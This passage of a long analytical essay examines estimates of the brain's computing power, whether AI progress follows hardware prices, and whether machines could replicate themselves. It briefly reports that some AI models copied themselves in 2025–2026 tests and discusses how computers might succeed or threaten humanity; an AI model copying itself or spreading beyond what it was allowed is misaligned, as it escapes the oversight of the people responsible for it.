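His second method treated the cortex as about 10⁸ columns of roughly 100 neurons each. If each column connects to 1 per cent of the others, there are 10¹⁴ links. At 100 signals a second on each link and one instruction per signal, the total is 10¹⁶ instructions a second, or 10 billion MIPS. The rounding matters because the number of links grows with the square of the number of columns. Sandberg's figure of 30 billion cortical cells gives 3 × 10⁸ columns, which would raise the total ninefold. His two alternatives span four orders of magnitude, with Moravec's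 estimate in the middle.

Moravec agreed that the retina is not typical but defended volume as the better guide. Evolution can build two small neurons or one twice as large with the same material and energy, so he expected it to maximise computing per unit of volume, however many cells that took. He added that the retina might be unusually efficient because vision matters so much, or unusually inefficient because it has to be transparent. He also rejected counting neural switching events, which had been the basis of his second method in 1978.

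Moravec's argument about cost is reasonable, but it assumes that all brain tissue is equally good at computing. Much of a human brain is white matter, the long-distance wiring between regions, which the retina largely lacks. If computing power depended only on volume, an elephant's brain, which he put at about five times human size in 1978, would have the power of about five human brains.

### Carlsmith's review

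The fullest later review is *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) by Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, who consulted more than 30 experts for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. It estimates how much computing would be enough to perform any cognitive task a brain can. In a summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), Carlsmith compares this to counting the bricks in an old bridge. The count shows how many bricks are enough to build such a bridge, but a better design might need fewer.

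| Method | Basis | FLOP/s for a whole brain |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | Cost of modelling the signals between neurons | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Retina, Moravec's figure | 10⁹ for the retina, scaled up by 10³ to 10⁶ | 10¹² to 10¹⁵ |
| Retina, neural networks | 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ for the retina, with the same scaling | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ |
| Visual cortex | An image classifier, scaled up | 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Communication | Signal traffic in brains and in supercomputers | 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |
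| Physical limit | Landauer's principle at 20 watts | At most about 7 × 10²¹ |

Carlsmith gives most weight to the mechanistic method. A brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and he thinks an average neuron fires only 0.1 to 1 times a second, so 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses every second. At 1 to 100 FLOP per signal, the total is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Computing when each neuron fires adds a similar amount. Sandberg had assumed 100 signals a second on every link, and this higher rate explains most of the gap between his column estimate and the lower part of Carlsmith's range.

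The retina estimates depend heavily on what the tissue is assumed to do. Moravec assumed that the retina detects edges and motion, but it also anticipates movement, adapts to changes in light, and signals when something expected fails to appear. Artificial neural networks that predict the retina's output use 10,000 to 100,000 times as much computing as Moravec allowed, though they may be inefficient, so the retina's work may not need that much. For the visual cortex, Carlsmith had to guess how much of it classifies images and how far the classifier falls short of human performance, and he describes these guesses as "very made-up".

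Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform a brain's tasks, given the right software, and puts the chance that they need more than 10²¹ FLOP/s below 10 per cent. He warns that the experts he interviewed may have leaned towards low estimates. Some of them want evidence before adding detail to a simple model of the neuron, while others want evidence before leaving out any of the biology. Experiments have not settled how much detail is needed even for the worm *C. elegans*. Researchers have had a map of the connections between its 302 neurons since 1986, but as of 2020 nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the worm across a wide range of situations.

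### Estimates since 2020

Lynn (2025), in *Direct dependencies between neurons explain activity*, found that models equivalent to simple artificial neurons explain most of the variability in neuronal activity across several species and brain regions. This supports low estimates of the computing needed per neuron, although the unexplained variability could still matter to what the brain does. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) gives higher estimates for a human brain, 8.6 × 10¹⁶ to 1.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s by one calculation and 6.2 × 10¹⁸ by another. The highest is about 6,000 times Carlsmith's 10¹⁵.

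The highest estimates are for emulation, which means reproducing the brain's internal workings as well as its behaviour. A 2008 study by Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated that this would take 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for a network of spiking neurons, 10²² for the neurons' detailed electrical behaviour, and 10²⁵ if the cells' chemistry matters too. Its estimates ranged from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ overall. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, find that the required level of detail is still unknown, so the range has not narrowed.

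Forecasters nevertheless tend to use figures near 10¹⁵. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) uses Carlsmith's number. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, multiplies it by 10 to 100 because the brain is so efficient, and allows for error by a factor of 100 either way. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10¹⁶, citing other neuroscience reviews, and calls it "a deliberately rough yardstick". The first two both start from Carlsmith's number, so they don't independently support it.

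### What an error does to the date

If matching a brain takes F times as much computing as estimated, a fixed sum will buy enough computing log₂ F doubling times later than forecast. A tenfold underestimate adds about 3.3 doubling times.

| Error in the brain estimate | Doublings | Delay if price-performance doubles every 18 months | Delay if it doubles every 2.5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.3 | 5 years | 8 years |
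| 100 times | 6.6 | 10 years | 17 years |
| 10,000 times | 13.3 | 20 years | 33 years |
| 10 billion times | 33.2 | 50 years | 83 years |

Carlsmith's mechanistic range and Sandberg's alternatives each span a factor of 10,000. By Carlsmith's figures, a $10,000 chip performed up to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s in 2020, so $1,000 bought about 10¹³. If a brain needs 10¹³, $1,000 already bought enough hardware that year. If it needs 10¹⁷, $1,000 will buy enough in about 2040 at the faster rate and 2053 at the slower one. The 95 per cent range for transistor prices thirty years ahead spanned a factor of about 1,200, so the brain estimate adds more uncertainty to the date than the price trend does.

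The forecast date also depends on the price assumed. Moravec thought human-like machines would make economic sense when their computing cost about $1,000. Grace argues that someone would build one at $1 million, because a computer that lasts three years and replaces a $50-an-hour worker would be worth about that much. Using the higher price brings the date forward by ten doublings, or 15 to 25 years. Grace also applied 2015 prices to the rival estimates of the brain's computing power and found that human-level hardware cost anywhere from $3 an hour to $1 trillion an hour.

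Advocates can fairly reply that even an enormous error in these estimates would delay their forecasts by only decades, as long as computing power keeps growing exponentially. At the efficiency ceiling described above for standard chips, however, a machine performing 10²¹ operations a second would draw about 200 kilowatts, and one performing 10²⁵ would draw about 2 gigawatts, roughly the output of two large nuclear reactors. If the highest estimates are right, a machine that matches the brain would never be affordable with chips of the present kind, however cheap the chips became.

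### Training, memory and the body

All these figures are for running a finished system, and training one takes far more computing. Carlsmith gives the example of an image-recognition network that uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify a picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as much. Moravec anticipated this in 1998, when he proposed that factory computers with perhaps 1,000 times a robot's power would do the learning and copy the results into every robot. Because the results can be copied, training does more to delay the first machine than to raise the price of later ones.

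Artificial systems also learn from far more text than people do. *Hostages* (2026) estimates that a person encounters 10⁸ to 10⁹ words by adulthood, while the largest networks train on about 10¹³ words or word fragments. But a child starts with a brain that evolution has already shaped. In the 1998 commentary, Moravec estimated that this shaping took no more than about 10¹⁸ survival experiments, which his figure of 100 million MIPS for the brain does not include.

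Memory can be a tighter limit than processing speed. Zanichelli and colleagues compare Japan's Earth Simulator of 2004 with El Capitan, a recent American supercomputer. Speed rose about 42,400-fold from one to the other, but memory rose only about 540-fold. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022) describes a model with 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses. Running on 14,012 GPUs, it took 65 seconds to simulate one second of brain activity.

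Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*, simulated the same number of neurons, connected by 100 trillion synapses. Their program sustained 2.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, only about 1 per cent of the peak speed of the processors it used. To save memory, it can regenerate each synapse from a formula when a signal arrives instead of storing it. This works because the synapses never change, which also means the simulated brain cannot learn.

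A brain also depends on a body to sense and act. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a disagreement over how much of that body an emulation would need. Some argue that motor skills fit a particular set of limbs and that hormones constantly alter mood and drives. Others point out that people keep their memories and identity after losing limbs or replacing organs, so a generic body might be enough.

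How closely a machine must copy the brain depends on the forecast. Machines that only have to outperform people can use any method that works, and Carlsmith thinks they might need less than 10¹³ FLOP/s, because neurons are noisy and evolution could not redesign the brain from scratch. Bernal's brains with synthetic cells have to preserve a particular person, as does the simulation that a surgeon substitutes for a brain in Moravec's essay. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. It could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably invent one. Preserving the actual memory would require emulating the brain, and the estimates of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s and above apply to emulation.

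## Whether ability follows hardware

Even an exact figure for the brain's computing power would only help predict when the hardware will arrive. The forecast also depends on its third premise, that software able to match people arrives soon after the computers to run it. In 1998 Moravec made a stronger claim, that AI programs improve at the same pace as researchers get faster machines. If he was right, the price curve for computing can also be used to roughly predict the progress of AI.

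### Vision, speech and chess

Moravec's most detailed evidence came from robot vision, where thirty years of work had shown what programs could do at different computing speeds. At 1 MIPS a program could track a white line, at 10 it could follow a patch with a complicated pattern, and at 100 it could follow a road. About 1,000 would be enough for a coarse three-dimensional picture of a robot's surroundings. Moravec thought 10,000 MIPS would be enough to find objects in a jumble, because programs could already do that in an hour or so at 10 MIPS.

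Good programs for reading print appeared in the late 1980s, when widely available computers reached 10 MIPS. People wrote the descriptions of letter shapes that these programs used. Above 100 MIPS, programs could learn unusual typefaces from examples. In 1992 researchers at Carnegie Mellon demonstrated Sphinx II, a speech recogniser that ran on a 15-MIPS workstation with 100 MIPS of extra signal-processing circuits. It had learned its word patterns from hundreds of hours of recordings. Faster computers therefore made it practical for programs to learn what programmers had previously written out.

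One objection was that computers had become 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990 while AI had made little progress. Moravec replied that AI programs had never received the extra power. Research groups had moved from machines costing millions of dollars to workstations costing $10,000, so each program still had about 1 MIPS. After 1990, the power available to each program doubled roughly every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998. Results followed the increase in power. In 1996, for example, a program running on a 50-MIPS computer took five weeks to prove an algebraic conjecture that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years.

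Chess programs escaped the hardware freeze because computer companies lent their best machines to chess programmers for the publicity. The programs rose from beginner's level in 1956 to world champion in 1997, while the number of move sequences they could explore grew ten-million-fold. Other branches of AI went without such hardware and stalled, which made the contrast with chess the closest thing Moravec had to a controlled experiment. But chess has exact rules and a clear winner, so a faster program can play better simply by looking further ahead. Even in chess, Moravec credited some of the progress to "a handful of good ideas" and to stored openings and endings.

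### The argument from evolution

Moravec also argued that people would find the software, because evolution had already found it by trial and error in what he estimated were at most 10¹⁸ survival experiments. Each small step had helped the animals that took it, and he thought engineers could take similar steps, occasionally checking how biology had solved a problem. His plan for robots covered in four decades what had taken vertebrates 400 million years, which is 10 million times as fast. He thought information technology as a whole was already advancing at about that speed.

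The number of experiments does not show how much computation it would take to repeat them. Suppose each one took only as much as simulating a housefly for a day. Moravec rated a housefly at 100 MIPS, so a day would take about 10¹³ instructions, and 10¹⁸ such days would take 10³¹. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude language models the company released that year took under 10²⁶ operations to train. That is less than a hundred-thousandth of the housefly figure, so engineers have found a kind of search that takes far less computation than replaying evolution, which could not have been predicted from the number 10¹⁸.

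There is also a selection effect, because anyone who asks how intelligence arose must live on a planet where it did, however unlikely that was. Intelligence evolved separately in octopuses, birds and mammals, as Moravec noted in the 1970s, so luck is a poor explanation for animal intelligence. The evidence against luck is weaker for human intelligence, which evolved only once.

### Whose computer sets the pace

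In the commentary on Moravec's paper, Hanson asked whether the pace of AI progress depends on the typical researcher's computer or the fastest one available to anyone in AI. If it depends on the typical computer, a funder could speed up AI by firing most researchers and buying supercomputers for the rest. If it depends on the fastest, Moravec had to show that this computer's power also did not grow from 1960 to 1990. Hanson thought some researchers had used Connection Machines, which were large parallel computers, before 1990.

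Moravec answered that AI had never had the money for a serious supercomputer and that the Connection Machines had disappointed their users. In 1992 he tried half a dozen ways of running his robot's mapping program on one with 4,096 processors, but never got more than about 40 MIPS of useful work from it, compared with 20 from his desktop workstation. He accepted that moving all the equipment to 1 per cent of AI sites would multiply their computing by 100, a lead of about seven years, but he expected the political backlash to cut funding by 90 per cent. Hanson replied that on Moravec's logic this would still speed up progress, because a hundredth of the researchers would share a tenth of the money and so have ten times as much each.

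Moravec then built a small model in which a researcher and a workstation each cost $100,000 a year. The workstation runs at 100 MIPS in year 1, full human performance needs 100 million MIPS, and the price of computing halves every year. Workstations must become a million times faster, which takes about 20 doublings, so 1,000 researchers with ordinary workstations have fast enough hardware in year 20. Firing some of the researchers pays for faster computers for the others.

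| Researchers | Computing power for each, in workstations | Year the hardware is fast enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 20 |
| 500 | 2 | 19 |
| 125 | 8 | 17 |
| 10 | 100 | 14 |

Firing 990 of the 1,000 researchers would bring the hardware forward by only six years, from 20 years away to 14. Moravec doubted that the remaining ten could finish the work by then, because many discoveries depend on luck, and "luck depends on having enough lottery tickets". Ten people working for 14 years put in 140 years of work, compared with 20,000 for a thousand people working for 20 years.

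Hanson called this the start of a model. It gave the year when the hardware would be ready but left out how many trials the researchers needed, what each trial cost and how the number of trials depended on the number of researchers. He asked for a production function, which is an economist's formula for the output that given inputs yield. One standard form would be

R = kC^a L^(1−a),

where R is the number of successful trials a year, C is the total amount of computing, L is the number of researchers and k is a constant. The exponent a, between 0 and 1, measures how much computing matters relative to people. Moving from 1,000 researchers to ten in Moravec's table leaves C unchanged and divides L by 100. If a is 0.9, successful trials continue at 63 per cent of the old rate. If a is 0.5, the rate falls to 10 per cent, and if a is 0.1, to less than 2 per cent. Moravec's claim that hardware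 sets the pace amounts to saying that a is close to 1, and neither his model nor his examples measured it.

### Fields limited by knowledge

Hanson also questioned the choice of examples. Many AI researchers had avoided chess, vision, speech and handwriting because they thought those fields needed faster computers. They had instead chosen fields they believed were limited by how much a program knew, where there was no particular reason for progress to track hardware.

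Moravec thought these researchers had made "a giant mistake" by trying to capture only the conscious surface of human thought. He believed that most intelligence is unconscious and needs trillions of operations a second and terabytes of accumulated knowledge. Hanson asked whether faster hardware would speed up gathering that knowledge. Moravec conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly got enormous computers, but maintained that computing was the limit under current conditions. He hoped that a commercial robot industry would pay for the necessary experiments and data.

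Włodzisław Duch, a researcher at Nicholas Copernicus University in Poland, objected in the same commentary that speed is only one of the necessary conditions. Japan's Fifth Generation project had advertised how many logical inferences its machines would perform each second, but it achieved little. Moravec replied by asking whether a mouse could achieve human intelligence. A mouse's brain is about a thousandth the size of a person's, and he estimated that AI researchers' computers had been a hundred million times too weak. This is a good argument that no software could have succeeded on those computers, but it does not show that software would succeed on faster ones.

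### Holland, Koza and Lanier on software

At the Stanford symposium in 2000, John Holland argued that the effectiveness of software was nowhere near doubling every 18 months, according to the notes in Ceptual Institute's *Robo-Souls*. He added that a lizard faces much more complicated problems than chess or Go. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier went further that year in his essay *One Half a Manifesto*, arguing that software gets slower and more bloated as hardware improves, using up the new capacity. He also argued that a small fault in a large program can bring down the whole system. If Lanier is right, faster chips lead to bigger programs but not more intelligent ones.

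John Koza's genetic programming experiments produced programs that nobody had written line by line. He measured the computing they used in "brain-seconds", assuming that a brain has about 10¹² connections and that each takes about a millisecond to process information. One brain-second is therefore 10¹⁵ operations, or nearly 12 days of work for a computer that performs a billion operations a second. The experiments began to produce results comparable to human work when they used between one and three brain-seconds.

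Koza's results support Moravec on one important point, that computing can replace some of the programmer's work. They also give an idea of how much more computing was still needed. Twenty years of a person's life come to about 600 million brain-seconds. At 10¹⁵ operations per brain-second, a training run of 10²⁶ operations comes to 100 billion brain-seconds, or about 3,200 years of one brain's activity.

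### Learning from data at scale

Holland and Lanier were right about software that people write by hand, but the most capable AI programs are no longer made that way. A language model begins as a network with random settings, which are adjusted as it learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. People write the learning procedure, and the network acquires its abilities from the data. Moravec correctly expected learning to take over as computers became faster, but the knowledge came mostly from text that people had already put on the web, with little contribution from a robot industry.

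Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tested how much the choice of training text matters. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a publicly known method of building and training a model and a public collection of text. They trained small models by combining methods and texts from different years, and compared the models' scores on ten fairly easy tests. Over the period, better data reduced the computing needed for a given score 12-fold, while better models reduced it 3.7-fold.

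This supports Hanson's suspicion that knowledge was a separate limit. Hardware still helped overcome it, because only fast computers can learn from so much text, and some of the best collections use a trained program to choose which pages to keep. Patel and Han also think that data quality may matter less in larger models, which have room for more mediocre text. They argue that better model designs have helped mainly by making large amounts of computing usable, since training tends to break down as networks grow.

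### How much of the progress came from computing

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to separate the contributions of computing and algorithms. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of ability and fitted the formula

ability = k ln F + b,

where F is the number of operations used in training, k measures how much extra computing helps, and b measures the quality of the algorithms, including the choice of data. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes that had the same training method. The average was 0.168, so each doubling of computing adds about 0.12 points. OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 1.05 points more than its GPT-4 of 2023. With no improvement in algorithms, that gain would have required about 500 times as much computing.

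The best models improved by about 0.55 points a year. Algorithms contributed roughly 0.30 of that, which is equivalent to cutting the computing needed for a given ability sixfold every year. The sixfold estimate is very uncertain because k differs between the three families of models that Ho and colleagues could use, and the yearly reduction could be anything from none to 50-fold.

Kaplan gives algorithms a larger role, writing that they have contributed most of the recent growth in ability. He adds that outsiders have usually overestimated how much computing went into training Claude. In a calculation like that of Ho and colleagues, overestimating a model's computing makes its algorithms look worse than they are. If the overestimates have grown over time, algorithms account for more than half of the progress.

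Yet Kaplan also calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are compatible, because researchers use computing to discover better algorithms as well as to train the final model. Many algorithms also work better at larger scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a made-up example of a design that improves efficiency by 10 per cent in a small training run and fourfold in one 100,000 times as large. Any division of that gain between the design and the hardware would be arbitrary. Scale may also explain why Patel and Han's small models imply a combined gain of less than twofold a year, while the central estimate of Ho and colleagues is sixfold.

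OpenAI's published record of its own models shows that progress can follow the price of chips only loosely. The record measures the size of a model's prediction errors in pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that this measure barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training and from models that reason at length before they answer.

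Pretraining then began to improve quickly again. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than from 2022 to early 2026. The trend in computing prices did not change nearly as much.

AI systems now also do some of the research, which complicates Hanson's production function. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, studied this effect at Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), ability was growing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025, and AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic removed most of the evidence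 METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the finding. But if it is right, a laboratory can add research labour by buying computers, and the distinction between C and L begins to disappear. This would make Moravec's thesis truer now than when he proposed it.

### Longer tasks and the problem of judgement

METR also measures ability by the length of the tasks a model can complete. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the time a human expert needs for tasks that the model should complete half the time. The horizon measures difficulty, and the model usually works several times faster than a person. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the horizon is 3.5 minutes for an early version of GPT-4 and 5 hours 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025.

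In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found horizons of up to 27 hours by November 2026 on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, and models usually matched or beat the skilled people tested on coding and optimisation tasks. The computing that a dollar buys doubles around every two years, so the horizon doubles more than six times for each doubling in price-performance. On these tasks, AI has progressed much faster than hardware, which contradicts both Moravec's claim that the two move at the same pace and Holland's doubt about software.

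The length of a task is an imperfect guide to its difficulty. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 models. It found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The choice of tasks also affects the estimated doubling time since 2023, which fell from 165 days to 131 when METR revised its collection in January 2026.

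Models do worse on tasks where success is hard to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This is partly because models are trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards them for successful answers. It works well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, but is harder to apply to a decision such as which line of research to pursue. A computer could also check the result of a chess game in Moravec's day, so his examples came from the kind of problem where extra computing helps most.

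Models seem to do less well on ordinary work than benchmarks suggest. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations from benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The benchmark-based estimates of how long a task models can complete 80 per cent of the time were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. If the gap stayed at 33-fold, real work would lag benchmarks by only about five doublings in task length, or a year and a half at METR's recent rate. Naam's stronger objection is that the gap has been growing, which would mean that progress on benchmarks carries over only partly to real work.

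### Why the hardware curve gave no date

Moravec treated the computing needed for human-level AI as fixed at 100 million MIPS and waited for its price to fall. But better algorithms reduce the amount needed. If present software needs D times as much computing as a budget will buy, the wait in years is

ln D / (ln p + ln s),

where p is the yearly growth in what the budget buys and s is the yearly factor by which better algorithms reduce the requirement. Suppose that D is a million and that price-performance doubles every two years, so p is 1.41. With no algorithmic progress, s is 1 and the wait is 40 years. At the central estimate of Ho and colleagues, s is 6 and the wait is six and a half years. At the top of their range, s is 50 and the wait is just over three years.

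D is also uncertain. An estimate based on the brain gives the amount of computing that would be enough with the right software, but D depends on the software people actually have, which could need far more. For some abilities, there may not yet be a method that works with any amount of computing, in which case D is undefined.

Moravec also underestimated how much companies would spend on computing. In 1998 he thought that nobody would use a $20 million supercomputer just to imitate one person. Companies have since spent billions of dollars a year on computing, partly because they can sell copies of one trained model to millions of customers. Moravec had himself described this advantage of copying, but he left it out of his timetable.

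## Machines that make more machines

However able computers become, people still have to build them. In *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book*, the geneticist Walter Bodmer (2022) recalls a meeting at which the AI pioneers John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg tried to persuade him that computers would evolve to succeed humans. He argues that this cannot happen unless computers learn to replicate "completely without human intervention" and keep getting better at it. A program that rewrites itself to become more intelligent does not meet this condition, because it has not reproduced.

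Bodmer adds that computers that cannot reproduce can never threaten human existence, unless they accidentally start a nuclear war. This is less convincing, since a machine can be dangerous without reproducing, and he worries about autonomous armed drones. But machines that killed everyone and could not build replacements would wear out within decades, so they would not become humanity's successors. His demand for continual improvement seems too strong. Machines that copied themselves completely but never improved could still spread, provided nothing better competed with them. Whether machines can copy themselves is a separate question from how the copies might evolve.

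### Von Neumann's scheme

Some people have argued that no machine could copy itself, even in principle. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), the report of a NASA summer study, gives several versions of the argument. One is that a machine can only make things simpler than itself, as an assembly line can make cars but cars can't make an assembly line. Another is that a machine would need a description of itself to make a copy. Because the description is part of the machine, it would have to include a description of the description, and so on without end.

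The mathematician John von Neumann found the way out in the 1940s. His machine has four parts:

- a constructor, which builds whatever a description specifies, given a supply of parts
- a copier, which duplicates a description without interpreting it
- a controller, which runs the other two in the right order
- a description of the constructor, the copier and the controller, stored on a tape

The controller first feeds the tape to the constructor, which builds a new constructor, copier and controller. The controller then has the copier duplicate the tape, puts the duplicate into the new machine and switches the machine on.

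The machine has to both read the tape and copy it, because offspring without a copy would have no instructions and could not reproduce, while copying alone would produce only more tapes. The tape does not have to describe itself, which would lead to an endless regress, because the copier reproduces its symbols one by one without interpreting them. Living cells do the same with DNA, which they read to make proteins and copy when they divide. Von Neumann worked this out before anyone knew the structure of DNA.

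Von Neumann first imagined a self-reproducing machine in a sea of spare parts. It picks up a part, checks whether its instruction tape calls for it, throws it back if not, and joins the right parts together. To get a result he could prove, he took up a suggestion from the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam and moved the problem to an endless chequerboard. Each square is in one of 29 states, and its next state depends on its present state and those of its four neighbours. Von Neumann showed that a pattern of squares could build any pattern of a certain class, including a copy of itself.

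The proof shows that self-copying is not contradictory, but it does not explain where the parts come from. Freitas and Gilbreath give the example of a robot that reproduces by inserting a fuse into another robot that is otherwise finished. This is easy because someone else has already built nearly all of the second robot.

### Closure

Engineers measure this outside help by closure, the share of its own parts, materials, energy and control information that a self-replicating system supplies for itself. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a catalogue of designs and experiments, ask whether the system can:

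- process every material it is made of (matter closure)
- make every component from those materials (parts closure)
- generate enough energy in the right forms (energy closure)
- direct every step itself (information closure)

A replicator must also make enough of each part, fast enough. A fully closed system still takes in ore and sunlight, but it collects them itself. Humans fall slightly short of matter closure because they cannot make vitamin C, and engineers call the components a replicator must import "vitamin parts".

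Suppose a factory on the Moon makes 96 per cent of its own mass, so every 100 kg of new factory needs 4 kg from Earth. If the factory starts at 100 tonnes and doubles every year, it needs 4 tonnes of imports in the first year and 2,048 tonnes in the tenth. If shipments are limited to 4 tonnes a year, the factory can add only 100 tonnes a year, and after ten years it weighs 1,100 tonnes instead of 102,400.

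Raising closure from 96 to 99.9 per cent cuts imports fortyfold, but that postpones the limit on growth by only about five doublings. The supplier can also stop the growth at any time by withholding the imports. Although 96 per cent closure would be a great success for a space agency, it is not enough for the succession forecast, because the machines would still depend on whoever makes the other 4 per cent.

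The last few per cent of closure are hard to reach because every machine that fills a gap has parts of its own, which may require more machines. Freitas and Merkle nevertheless see no reason in principle why closure could not reach 100 per cent. They point out that the factories of the United States, taken together, can make more factories. Critics answer that this system includes people, whom the factories do not make. Freitas and Merkle reply that a system which produces all of its own structure counts as self-replicating even if humans control it. That is a reasonable definition, but it does not meet Bodmer's condition. As an example of information closure, they cite computer viruses, which spread without human direction. National industry therefore demonstrates closure of matter and parts, and viruses demonstrate closure of information, but nobody has yet combined them in one system.

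### NASA's lunar factory

The most detailed attempt to design such a system came from the NASA study, whose team met for ten weeks in the summer of 1980. The team proposed landing a 100-ton "seed" factory on the Moon, which would use only local materials to expand and eventually build further factories. In the layout that Freitas and Zachary (1981) describe, paving robots melt the soil with focused sunlight to make a floor of basalt slabs, and mining robots dig a circular pit around the site. One part of the factory extracts chemical elements from the soil, another turns them into components, including electronics, and a third assembles the components into machines.

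The designers planned for a replication time of about a year. They argued that lunar soil could supply the necessary materials, but acknowledged that rigorously demonstrating parts closure would require listing every screw, washer and spring in the seed. Other studies of the period put closure at 90 to 96 per cent, but according to Freitas and Merkle those figures are for space factories that did not copy themselves.

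The team intended the growth to stop eventually. In one plan, each factory builds three copies and then switches to useful products, so three generations of copying bring the total to 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 factories. People on Earth could reprogram them throughout.

The study also proposed four stages of testing, each with less outside help:

1. A robot assembles a copy of itself from finished parts and gives it the operating program. The copy must then do the same, to show that it is fertile.
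2. The robot also assembles other useful products.
3. The robot starts from metal bars and sheets. It makes every part itself, including the parts of the machines that make parts.
4. The system starts from soil and ore.

### What physical machines have achieved

Most physical demonstrations belong to the first of these stages. In the 1950s the geneticist Lionel Penrose made wooden blocks that, when shaken in a tray, hooked together in the same pattern as a pair already linked. In 2005 engineers at Cornell University built a tower of four motorised cubes that assembled a second tower in about two and a half minutes. The engineers placed the new cubes within the first tower's reach, and each cube already contained its motor and processor, so the tower only had to assemble finished parts.

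RepRap, a 3D printer that first copied its own plastic parts in 2008, makes components instead of just joining them. But people have to buy its motors, electronics and metal rods and put the printer together. In 2021 biologists reported that clusters of frog cells could sweep loose cells into piles that became new clusters. The loose cells were already alive, so the clusters didn't have to build the complex machinery inside them.

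Freitas and Zachary reported that the Japanese company Fanuc was about to open a plant where robots would make other robots, with 100 people supervising. Fanuc expected annual output to grow from $70 million to $300 million in five years with a staff of 200, less than a tenth of the usual number. Such a plant needs far less labour to make a robot, but it still buys materials and chips from factories that its robots did not build.

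No machine is known to have completed the third stage. On the fourth, *Are self replicating machines feasible* starts from a 72 kg experimental package for extracting water and oxygen from lunar soil. Extracting oxygen is a step towards matter closure, but a factory would also need metals, glass, lubricants and semiconductors for its machinery.

### The problem of making chips

Computer chips are the hardest parts for a replicator to make. Freitas and Merkle estimate that a chip-making machine weighs about 35,000 times as much as its product. At one chip a minute, it would need 24 days to make its own weight in chips. This understates the problem, because the machine makes only chips, not the parts for another chip-making machine. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Each weighs 150 tonnes or more and contains over 100,000 parts, which thousands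 of suppliers help to make. A replicator that made all its own parts would have to reproduce that whole supply chain.

Chips are light, so a Moon base could import them cheaply, but in the succession forecast no human supplier remains. Machines could also use cruder chips. In the online discussion of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series of essays on how fast automated industry could grow, one commenter suggests that older kinds of chip would be much easier to produce in large numbers. But if efficiency improves by 40 per cent a year, as Epoch AI estimates, chips ten years behind the best need about 29 times as much electricity for the same work.

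Freitas and Merkle prefer to avoid the problem by building with individual atoms. They describe a design for a manipulator arm with about 4 million atoms but only 50 parts, which could in theory assemble its own mass in four seconds. But nobody has built the arm, and a replicator would also need a way to supply it with the right atoms and instructions.

### Copying software

A program can copy itself without any of this equipment. In tests in 2025 and 2026, some AI models were able to copy themselves. Such copying creates no hardware, so a program that doubles every hour on a network of 1,000 computers fills them all in ten hours and then has to stop until somebody builds more. For this reason Freitas and Merkle limit their catalogue to systems that copy physical objects, "not mere patterns of information".

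Copying software makes one part of von Neumann's scheme almost free. As Moravec proposed, manufacturers can copy what one robot has learned into every new one. The constructor is still expensive, so how fast machines could multiply depends on how fast factories can make more factories.

### Three stages of an "industrial explosion"

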